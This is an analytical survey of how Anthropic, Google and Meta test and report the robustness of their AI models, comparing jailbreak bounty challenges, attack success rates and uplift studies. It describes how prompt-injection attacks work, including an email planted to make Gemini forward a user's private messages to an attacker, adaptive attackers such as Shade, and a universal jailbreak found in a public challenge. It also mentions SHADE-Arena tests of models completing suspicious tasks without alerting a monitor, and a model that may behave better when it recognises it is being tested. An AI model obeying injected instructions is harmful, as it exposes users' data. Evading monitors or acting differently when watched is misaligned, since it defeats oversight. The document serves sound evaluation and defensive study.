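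The decision on CB-2 was much closer and depended mainly on expert judgement. The red teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a specialist to do. But across the red teaming, the uplift trials and the tabletop exercise, the model rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also tended to go along with flawed plans, sometimes after identifying the flaws itself. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2, but warned that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

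Readers could at least compare a ratio with a published threshold for Opus 4, but Anthropic published no numerical threshold for the human exercises that decided its assessment of Mythos 5. Although a single number would have suggested false precision with groups this small, outsiders now have to trust how Anthropic weighed the experts' comments. Anthropic also acknowledges as a limitation that none of the exercises tested whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

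In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model the same classification, CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5, so the earlier findings also informed this decision.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic again concluded that its most capable model was below CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the overall impression.

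The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the people it was compared with had more resources. They estimate the difference at two to ten times, but this is rough, since the prices and wages they quote imply six to fifteen times, excluding the cost of the model's hardware. Their larger complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to check for other dangers. They propose that an outside organisation see all the unpublished evidence and publish its own conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

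## Claude under repeated attack, measured by success rates

The biology tests in Anthropic's cards mostly measure what Claude can do. Anthropic tests separately whether attackers can get past Claude's training and the safeguards around it. It reports many of these results as attack success rates, sometimes both after one attempt and after a hundred or more. These rates are more informative than the number of hours spent testing, but they are hard to compare because the attackers, targets and safeguards differ from test to test, even within one card.

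### Anthropic's 2024 list of methods

Anthropic had complained about such differences itself. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) points out that developers may test for the same danger with different techniques, or use one technique in different ways, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems. The post lists the methods Anthropic had tried:

- "Policy Vulnerability Testing", in which outside specialists examine topics such as child safety and elections in depth
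- work with experts on national security risks, including biological weapons
- tests in other languages and cultures, such as a project in Singapore in four languages
- automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks and Anthropic trains another to resist them
- tests with images
- attacks by crowdworkers, and by thousands of volunteers at a public event in 2023

The post also describes turning specialists' prompts into large automated tests, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

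In a post, Anthropic asked governments to fund technical standards for red teaming and to set up a certification process for organisations that do it. The post is closer to a catalogue than to the proposed framework for standardisation that Lazzaro (2024) described in the Fortune article *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*. It doesn't specify how many attempts testers should make or what should count as a success, so two developers could both follow it and publish success rates that can't be compared.

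### Ten questions and no universal jailbreak

Constitutional classifiers are programs that screen messages to and from Claude and block dangerous material about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In its first challenge, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

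*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a jailbreaking challenge that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many they got Claude to answer. An answer counted if a language model, using a rubric, judged that it had at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions.

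None of the 113 reports did. Nine succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

One report at first seemed to succeed on everything, but the researchers discovered that a mistake in the deployed system let Claude continue for up to 128 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, after a classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count this as a classifier failure, which is fair when judging whether the classifiers work, but an attacker would still have received the information.

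Anthropic's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate that Sharma and colleagues made from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A bigger qualification is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Few customers would accept that, so the challenge showed that very strict classifiers could resist attack, but not that Anthropic had a version it could sell.

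### What changed in the public challenge

Anthropic then let anyone try. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that it updated as the results came in, covers both challenges.

| | First challenge | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Invited applicants | Anyone |
| Participants | About 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
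| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | After submitting a report | From an automated grader during the attack |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The two counts of participants measure different things. In the first challenge, an active participant had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. In the public challenge, Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so that count probably leaves out everyone who tried and failed that question.

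Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had used methods too narrow to qualify. It paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second complete success.

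Too much changed between the challenges to say why the second system was broken. The second, public challenge had fewer questions, all on one subject, and participants learned quickly whether an answer was good enough. Its classifiers were probably also less strict. By then Anthropic had built improved classifiers for chemical weapons that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and the challenge seems to have used those or similar ones.

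Anthropic argues that the public challenge was easier than a real attack. A criminal could test an answer only by carrying out its instructions. Anthropic would also be watching for suspicious users and fixing weaknesses, whereas it left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long challenge. These points are reasonable, but a criminal could spend more than a week on an attack.

In an automated test of the improved classifiers, Anthropic had generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. The low average success rate did not rule out a universal jailbreak, and people found one within a week.

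The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the stricter goal by arguing that a novice needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each of ten necessary answers, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The goal suits the threat from novices that Anthropic had in mind, but Willison's objection applies to attackers with scientific training, who may lack only one or two answers and could get them from a partial jailbreak.

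### Paying for results or for time

Anthropic has continued to offer bounties. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers systems already in use. Anthropic has also had other organisations test the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the classifiers' successors, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for red teaming several versions, and also thank the HackerOne participants.

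A bounty pays for successful attacks, while a hired team is normally paid for its time. This makes a failure to find anything easier to interpret when it comes from a hired team, which can agree on its hours and access in advance and record everything it tried. In an open bounty, participants come and go, and those who fail have little reason to explain what they did, which is why Anthropic had to estimate the hours from logs. But a bounty also attracts people the developer would never have thought of hiring.

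The payment rules also influence the attacks. In the first challenge, participants earned the full reward for an answer with half the detail, so they had no financial reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that collected points without being especially useful. They concluded that the evaluation, rather than the classifiers, had been the weakest part of the system.

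### Three attackers in the Opus 4.5 card

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports many more attacks, most of them made by software. It contains three sets of prompt injection tests.

| Attacker | What it attacked | Attempts | Safeguards beyond the model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark | Agents using various tools | 1, 10 and 100 | Not stated |
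| Gray Swan's Shade | Coding agents | 1 and 200 | None |
| Gray Swan's Shade | Agents operating a computer | 1 and 200 | Tested with and without |
| Anthropic's own attacker | Claude's browser extension | 100 per environment | None, old and new |

People wrote the attacks in the ART benchmark. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan, UK AISI and others describe a public competition that spring in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. An attack succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

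More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's overall success rate is higher, at 12.7%, apparently because it divides by the number of user sessions, each of which could include many attempts.

Gray Swan kept successful attacks for the benchmark, and for the Opus 4.5 test it chose those that had worked on several models. The attacks were therefore strong, but the attackers had written them months before Opus 4.5 came out and could not adapt them to it.

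The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The card shows these rates only in charts. VentureBeat reports the same three numbers as Shade's results against coding agents, but later in the same article gives 4.7% as the benchmark score. The numbers come from the benchmark, and Shade's success rate in coding was far lower.

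In its launch post, which Willison quotes, Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". That was true on this benchmark, where attack success rates against rival models reached 92%, but an attacker with a hundred attempts still succeeded against Opus 4.5 more often than not.

### Why 4.7% became 63% instead of 99%

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula given earlier would predict

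1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% after ten attempts, and

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99% after a hundred.

The reported rate after ten attempts is slightly below this prediction, but the rate after a hundred is far below it. The most likely explanation is again that some targets are much harder than others, as some questions were in the first classifier challenge.

The numbers fit surprisingly well with a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest.

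| Attempts | Every target equally hard | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The fit does not prove that 37% of the targets are immune. If attacks on those targets succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the results after a hundred attempts would look almost the same.

The attacks may also be too similar to count as separate attempts. The benchmark paper describes groups of successful attacks that followed nearly the same template. A model that resists one of them will probably resist the others, so a hundred stored attacks may contain far fewer distinct ideas. Someone who could write new attacks for Opus 4.5 might break targets that the stored ones could not. Anthropic warns in the card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

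### How Shade adapts

Shade was meant to be that kind of attacker. Anthropic used it because a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Shade combines three ways of improving its attacks:

1. It searches through possible attacks for ones that work better.
2. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, so later attacks can build on earlier results.
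3. It draws on insights from people.

Anthropic doesn't say how much Shade practised on Opus 4.5 before the test. It also doesn't define success in detail, though presumably an attack succeeded only if the agent followed the hidden instructions.

| Opus 4.5 | Mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | Extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
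| Computer use, no added safeguards | Extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Standard | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Computer use, added safeguards | Extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Standard | 0.32% | 14.3% |

The 0% for computer use comes from extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The figure is misleading without that detail, because in standard mode with no added safeguards, Shade succeeded against more than a quarter of the targets.

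The formula overestimates Shade's success too. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the success rate after 200 attempts would be about 75%, but the reported rate in coding was 17.5%. Learning from failures should push the rate above the formula's prediction, so the differences between targets must have outweighed that effect.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of scenarios, but every computer use rate after 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, including those for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. If so, the fall from 28.6% to 14.3% with safeguards would be from four scenarios to two. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose with safeguards, from 85.7% to 92.9%, but that would be a difference of one scenario and is probably chance.

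The 0% is also uncertain, because no successes in 14 independent scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 as having "fully saturated" the benchmark and says it will develop stronger attacks.

The browser test uses yet another denominator, the total number of attacks the model encountered. Anthropic says in a separate post that its attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the chance of succeeding at least once in those 100 attempts would be higher than 1.4% even with the new safeguards.

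### Adversarial tests with other names

Anthropic calls the *automated behavioural audit*, in which one Claude model investigates another, its largest single source of evidence about Opus 4.5's behaviour, though the name doesn't include "red teaming". The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts from a short instruction describing a worrying situation. It can then write the user's messages, invent the results of the target's actions, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic ran about 600 instructions three times each, and Sonnet 4.5 also scored the roughly 1,800 conversations.

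Much of this resembles the automated red teaming of Perez and colleagues. Some of the audit is adversarial, such as attempts to get the model to cooperate with misuse. But the auditor also looks for harmful behaviour the model initiates, such as deceiving a user, and scores good qualities such as warmth. The results are average scores for each kind of behaviour, not attack success rates.

Opus 4.5 scored more than 60% lower than Opus 4.1 on overall misaligned behaviour. A Claude model both questioned the target and scored its answers, so it might have shared the target's blind spots. Anthropic partly addressed this by running 362 further investigations with Petri, a public version of the tool, using GPT-5 as a second auditor and models from three developers as scorers.

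*SHADE-Arena* is unrelated to Gray Swan's Shade, as Anthropic notes in the card. It tests sabotage, which VentureBeat describes as checking whether a model can complete suspicious tasks without alerting an automated monitor. A high success rate is a bad result in both. In Shade's tests it means that attacks on Claude often work, while in SHADE-Arena it means that Claude, as the attacker, often completes the suspicious tasks undetected.

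### The 2026 cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 kept the ART benchmark and the tests with adaptive attackers. According to the website SuperAlign, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts. In computer use without added safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

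These second-hand numbers need some caution, but 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, which fits the earlier pattern. If they are right, Opus 4.6 did much worse in computer use than Opus 4.5. That could be because the newer model was easier to hijack or, equally, because Gray Swan had improved Shade, as Anthropic had said it wanted. Separating these explanations would require testing Opus 4.5 again with the newer attacker.

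By July, the headline test had changed. Anthropic says it tested Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer agents, influence operations and prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both models faced the same test, so the lower rate is good evidence of progress.

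The 2.0% and Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts come from different benchmarks, so the roughly 17-fold difference doesn't measure how much safer Claude became. The 2026 figure comes from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, whereas the ART benchmark also includes direct attacks and jailbreaks, and Gray Swan chose its attacks because they had worked on several models. Gray Swan also allowed 15 attempts in its test of GPT-6 Astra, so that result is more comparable to the 2.0%, provided the attacks and safeguards were the same.

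The Decoder also reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. With that many independent scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, much lower than the 19% upper limit for Opus 4.5 in computer use. The 2.3% limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like the ones Anthropic used.

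## Gemini, tested by in-house teams and reported in short model cards

Google's model cards for Gemini mostly describe red teaming in words, whereas Anthropic's cards give attack success rates that readers can compare and dispute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for example, is eight pages long, covers the results of human red teaming in one paragraph, and gives no success rate. Google has published much more about some of its tests in longer reports and papers, but readers have to know which document covers which test.

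### Outside groups for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

Google began working with a small set of independent outside groups for Gemini 1.0, whose technical report came out in December 2023. Google described three kinds of work by these groups: structured evaluations, qualitative probing and unstructured red teaming. OpenAI had used "red teaming" for much the same kind of probing when it released GPT-4 in spring 2023.

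The outside groups had access to a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. They could chat with it or send it requests from their own software, and they could turn its safety filters down or off. The filters are separate from the model, so turning them off left its refusal training in place and did not give the groups a helpful-only model. The groups also met regularly with Google's teams to present their work and hear suggestions about what to evaluate next, which gave Google some influence over what they tested.

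### Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics considered this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In response, a Google spokesperson cited two kinds of internal testing: development evaluations and assurance evaluations.

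In Google's technical reports, development evaluations track a model's progress during and after training. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations at important stages, for governance and review. A reader can't tell from either name whether anyone attacked the model.

When the card did appear, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston criticised it for leaving out details of red teaming, among other things. He told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users.

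Google's documents give some support to the second explanation. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that Google will publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next will follow the general release of the 2.5 series. By 9 May, people had been using the preview for about six weeks. The policy explains why the details came late, but it doesn't show when Google completed the tests.

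Google describes its model cards as a source of "essential information". The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compares technical reports to academic papers and refers readers to them for more detail. Google DeepMind publishes full results for the most dangerous capabilities in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. A short card is useful to a customer who wants an overview, but the purpose of each document doesn't explain why a card should omit details that would fit on one line, such as how many people red teamed the model.

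### An email that steals other emails

Google DeepMind published a far more detailed account of one kind of red teaming in a separate paper. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the team attacked Gemini 2.0 with software and used what they learned to improve Gemini 2.5. All 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

In their example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and sort unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing hostile instructions. Gemini fetches the new emails, reads the instructions, and forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice.

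The attacker doesn't know what the private emails contain or exactly what the user will ask. The researchers therefore define the best attack as the text *x* with the highest average success over all the requests and private data it might meet:

average success = E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

Here *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data, and *M* is what the model produces after reading *u*, *d*, and the attacker's text. *A* is an automatic check that equals 1 if the model issues a command that would send the private data to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

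No attacker can calculate this average, because nobody knows every user's request and private data. Instead, the software uses invented users with invented secrets and searches for the text that fails on the smallest share of them. The researchers then measure the text's success on examples not used in the search.

A success rate in this test therefore means something different from the rates in Anthropic's cards. Shade's rate after 200 attempts measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds against a target. Shi and colleagues were mainly interested in universal attacks, where one text works on many users. Such an attack could be serious even at a low success rate. If a million people received the same email and asked an unprotected Gemini to read it, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 thefts.

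The automatic check also avoids most of the disagreement that Ganguli and colleagues found among people rating harmful conversations. But its formula is strict, so an attack that got Gemini to send the data in the wrong format would count as a failure even if it was close to working.

The researchers considered attackers with two levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's final output and so learns only whether each attempt worked. A grey-box attacker can also see, or estimate, how likely the model was to produce the output the attacker wanted. This makes it much easier to improve an attack, because a failure that came close looks different from one that got nowhere. (This is not the grey-box access that the firms testing GPT-6 Astra had.)

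### What happened when the attacks adapted

The researchers attacked the model alone, without the safeguards built into Google's products. Their experiments became progressively harder for the defender:

1. The researchers attacked Gemini 2.0 without added defences.
2. They added defences and tested them with attacks that didn't change.
3. They adapted the attacks to the defences.
4. They trained Gemini 2.5 on hostile examples and attacked it adaptively too.

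The defences they studied included a classifier that inspects the material Gemini retrieves, paraphrasing that material, and having the model check its own behaviour. Many defences that did well against the fixed attacks failed after subtle changes to those attacks. A developer that had stopped at the second step could have truthfully reported good results from automated red teaming, even though attackers could still have easily got past its product's defences by revising an email.

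The researchers report that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities, whereas earlier academic work had often found that such training makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. But they also say that this training is "clearly not sufficient" alone. It improves resistance to known attacks, and nobody can list all the possible ones. The paper's appendices tabulate the results for the undefended model, the fixed attacks and the adaptive attacks.

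Models that are better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A weak model may resist an attack only because it can't carry out what the attacker wants. A low attack success rate for an older or smaller model is therefore not necessarily a sign of good security, and a newer model may do worse unless its developer trains it to resist.

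In a post accompanying the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) says that "our internal Gemini team constantly attacks Gemini" using automated red teaming. Testing in-house lets the team use the same system to attack past, current and future versions, including ones that no outsider has seen. But Google also uses the results to improve the model's defences, so, as with GPT-Red and Astra, the model may become better at resisting its developer's attacker than an outsider's.

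### What the Gemini 3 Pro card contains

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025, the month it released the model. The card divides the testing as follows.

| Google's name | Who does it, according to the card | Result in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Training and development evaluations | Not stated | Five automated scores, given as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Human red teaming | Specialist teams outside the model development team | One paragraph of words |
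| Automated red teaming | Not stated | None |
| Ethics and safety reviews | Not stated | None |
| Frontier Safety Framework evaluations | Not stated | A table of scores and short verdicts |

Google says the list is not complete, and it doesn't include assurance evaluations or external safety testing.

Google states that the five scores are for automated evaluations "and not human evaluation or red teaming", but a hurried reader could take them for red-teaming results because they come just before the paragraph on human red teaming. The scores are also hard to interpret. The text safety score changed by −10.4%, which seems to be an improvement because the test counts policy violations, but the card doesn't give either model's violation rate. If it is an improvement, and the change is in percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken the policies in at least 10.4% of the test.

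Google says Gemini 3 Pro does better on safety overall than its predecessor, though it did slightly worse on the multilingual test (+0.2%) and the image test (+3.1%). Google's staff reviewed these losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not "egregious".

The card reports three results from human red teaming: Gemini 3 Pro met the launch thresholds for child safety, it performed similarly to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content policies, and a wider search for problems outside the strict policies "found no egregious concerns". The card doesn't include the thresholds, the number of testers, their hours or the version they used. It also gives no absolute result for content policies, so "similar or improved" could mean that both models are very safe or that both are mediocre.

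The policies also limit what this work could find. They cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. Shi and colleagues call this "safety" and use "security" for protection against deliberate manipulation. They note that even a perfectly safe model could obey a hostile email that asks it to forward messages, because forwarding messages is normally a legitimate task. A good result on content policies is therefore not evidence that Gemini protects private data. The card says that automated red teaming covered both safety and security, but it gives no result for that testing.

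Google doesn't always use "red teaming" in the same way. In a post about Workspace, its office software, Google describes human red teaming as adversarial simulations in which specialised teams carry out attacks. That is much closer to the computer security meaning than checking a model against content policies is.

The Frontier Safety Framework evaluations measure capability, so a high score is a warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risk without additional protections. In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. These results triggered an alert, but Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

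Later cards give even less detail about method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, repeats much of the paragraph on human red teaming almost word for word. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. Reusing a description is reasonable if the procedure hasn't changed, but it doesn't show how much of Google's usual procedure was carried out for the new model.

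### Independent of the model team, or of Google

Google's human red teamers "sit outside of the model development team", according to the model card. The card doesn't name their employer, so they could work in another department of Google. They would then be independent of the people who built the model but not of the company that sells it.

Even this limited independence is useful, because the testers are not evaluating their own work. Google also says that only "high-level findings" go back to the model team. If that team never sees the exact prompts, it can't train the model on them, which avoids one of the problems with the before-and-after examples in GPT-4's card. But Google still sets the thresholds, decides when to release the model and chooses what to publish. An internal team that disagreed with a release would have no obvious way to tell the public.

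The card for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention outside testers. Reviewing the card and the safety framework report together, thezvi complained about "how little we know about external testing" and saw no good reason for leaving the testers unnamed. Google states that its own trust and safety teams and "external raters" red team the Gemini app, but the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, notes that Google doesn't name the raters.

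Google does sometimes name outside testers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that four organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, would help test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Google could not see the questions in advance, which makes this testing more independent than testing by a separate department within Google, though answering benchmark questions is not red teaming.

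### Gemini 4 Argon, in 14 pages or 217

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and first gave it to a group of trusted cybersecurity workers. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google said that internal and external red teams had tested its safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google was still adjusting those safeguards, so the red teams may have tested a weaker version than the public later received. The trusted users got a version without cyber guardrails, so the claim about cyber safeguards did not apply to them.

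The wider release followed in mid-October, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. According to thezvi's summary of the card in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure him. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google uses the same words only about child safety, so the phrase may cover less of the red teaming here than it seems to.

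Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates activities that could easily all be called "red teaming". It assesses the model's capabilities separately for each major danger. "Independent External Safety Testing" has an overview and parts on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Another chapter covers attacks on the safeguards. It explains how Google judges the severity of a jailbreak and has separate sections on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological harm. A reader told only that the model had satisfied its thresholds would not know which of these activities the statement referred to.

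The difference matters because the capability findings were more worrying. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for helping with serious cyberattacks or the one for biological information. This doesn't contradict the red team result, because capability tests and safeguard tests measure different things.

Google says it publishes the longer report because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks responsibly requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public". This reason does not explain why the model card leaves out the details.

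Thezvi welcomed the extra length but often could not tell what a score meant. He accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He also said that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the results could overstate how safely it behaves with customers, although he found evidence for and against this.

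The reporting on prompt injection leaves out details needed to interpret the results. Google says in the safety report's summary that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios", which could mean 51% or 99%. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. If that is the success rate for each independent attempt, an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time with 15 attempts and about half the time with a hundred. If it already accounts for repeated attempts, Argon is much more robust. The 0.7% therefore can't be ranked against Claude Opus 5's 2.0%, which was the rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test.

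## Meta and developers that publish less

Meta's papers on its Llama models include a measure of how quickly testers found failures and controlled studies of whether a model helps attackers, both of which Google's short model cards lack. Meta also let people download these models, which limits what a test of their safeguards can show. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek disclose less, and for some of their models a reader can't tell whether anyone tried to break the safeguards before release.

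### Failures found per person per hour

Meta's *Llama 2* (July 2023) uses "red teaming" as a colloquial name for "various kinds of *proactive* risk identification". More than 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors took part. Some were specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. A later survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), describes all of them as experts. *Llama 2* doesn't support that, although Meta made the mistake easy by referring to "a set of experts" when it defined its main measure.

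Each participant joined a small team that focused on one risk or one type of attack. They saw a few examples, wrote their own conversations with the model, and rated the risk in each on a five-point scale. Meta used the results to train the next version, which the testers then attacked. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone produce weapons, but says only that the findings were "marginal" and that it dealt with them.

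To track progress over several months, Meta calculated

γ = prompts that drew a violating answer ÷ hours of testers' work

Meta calls this number the model's robustness, though a lower value is better. For the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which means a tester went from finding a failure about every 33 minutes to finding one about every two hours and 13 minutes. Meta doesn't give the rate for the larger versions.

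The rate has an advantage over an attack success rate, because it includes the effort of inventing the attack. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lacks this kind of evidence. But γ depends on the testers as well as the model, since it is the product of two numbers:

γ = prompts tried per hour × share of prompts that succeed

A tester who tries 12 prompts an hour and succeeds with 15% of them averages 1.8 successes an hour. If the model improves and only 3.75% succeed, the rate falls to 0.45. The rate also falls to 0.45 if the model doesn't change but the tester gets tired or bored and tries only three prompts an hour.

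Skill matters even more, because a few testers can find most of the failures. If two of ten testers each find 7.2 failures an hour and the other eight each find 0.45, the average is 1.8. If the two best testers miss the next round, the average drops to 0.45 even though the model hasn't changed.

Practice should have the opposite effect, because testers who learn from earlier rounds should find more failures. A falling rate despite their experience would therefore be stronger evidence of a safer model. Meta doesn't say whether the same people came back each time, how many hours they worked or how many prompts they tried. A fourfold fall is large, and the model probably did improve, but changes in the testers or their effort could explain some of it. Meta could have checked by having the same people attack the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which was which.

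The rate also counts every violation equally, whether the model gave unqualified medical advice or helped to plan a crime.

Meta also tracked the share of previously successful prompts that each new version rejected, which averaged 90%. Like other tests that reuse only successful prompts, this one can overstate the improvement.

### Llama 3's uplift studies

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported two uplift studies under a separate heading from its red teaming.

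| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees, 31 of them security experts | Teams of two people with low or moderate skill |
| Comparison | The same people without the model, then with it | Some teams with the model, others without |
| Time | One hour without and one hour with | Six hours |
| Task | Simulated hacking challenges | Writing a fictitious plan for an attack |
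| Result | No significant uplift | No significant uplift |

Participants in both studies could use the internet throughout, so the studies measured what Llama 3 added to a search engine.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a companion paper, adds that 141 employees volunteered for the cyber study, 97 were eligible and 85 had a session booked. The 62 participants are those who completed both hours. Each person worked both with and without the model, which removes differences in skill between groups, a serious problem in small trials. But everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made people faster in the second hour and exaggerated the model's help, while tiredness could have hidden it. The two hours also used different challenges, which Meta considered similar in difficulty. Giving half the participants the model first, and swapping the challenges around, would have balanced out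 these effects.

The chemical and biological study had a proper comparison group. Specialists scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and chance of success, using a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds to reduce individual bias. The teams with Llama 3 could also use it to search hundreds of relevant scientific papers Meta had preloaded. This should have made uplift easier to find, which makes the negative result somewhat more convincing.

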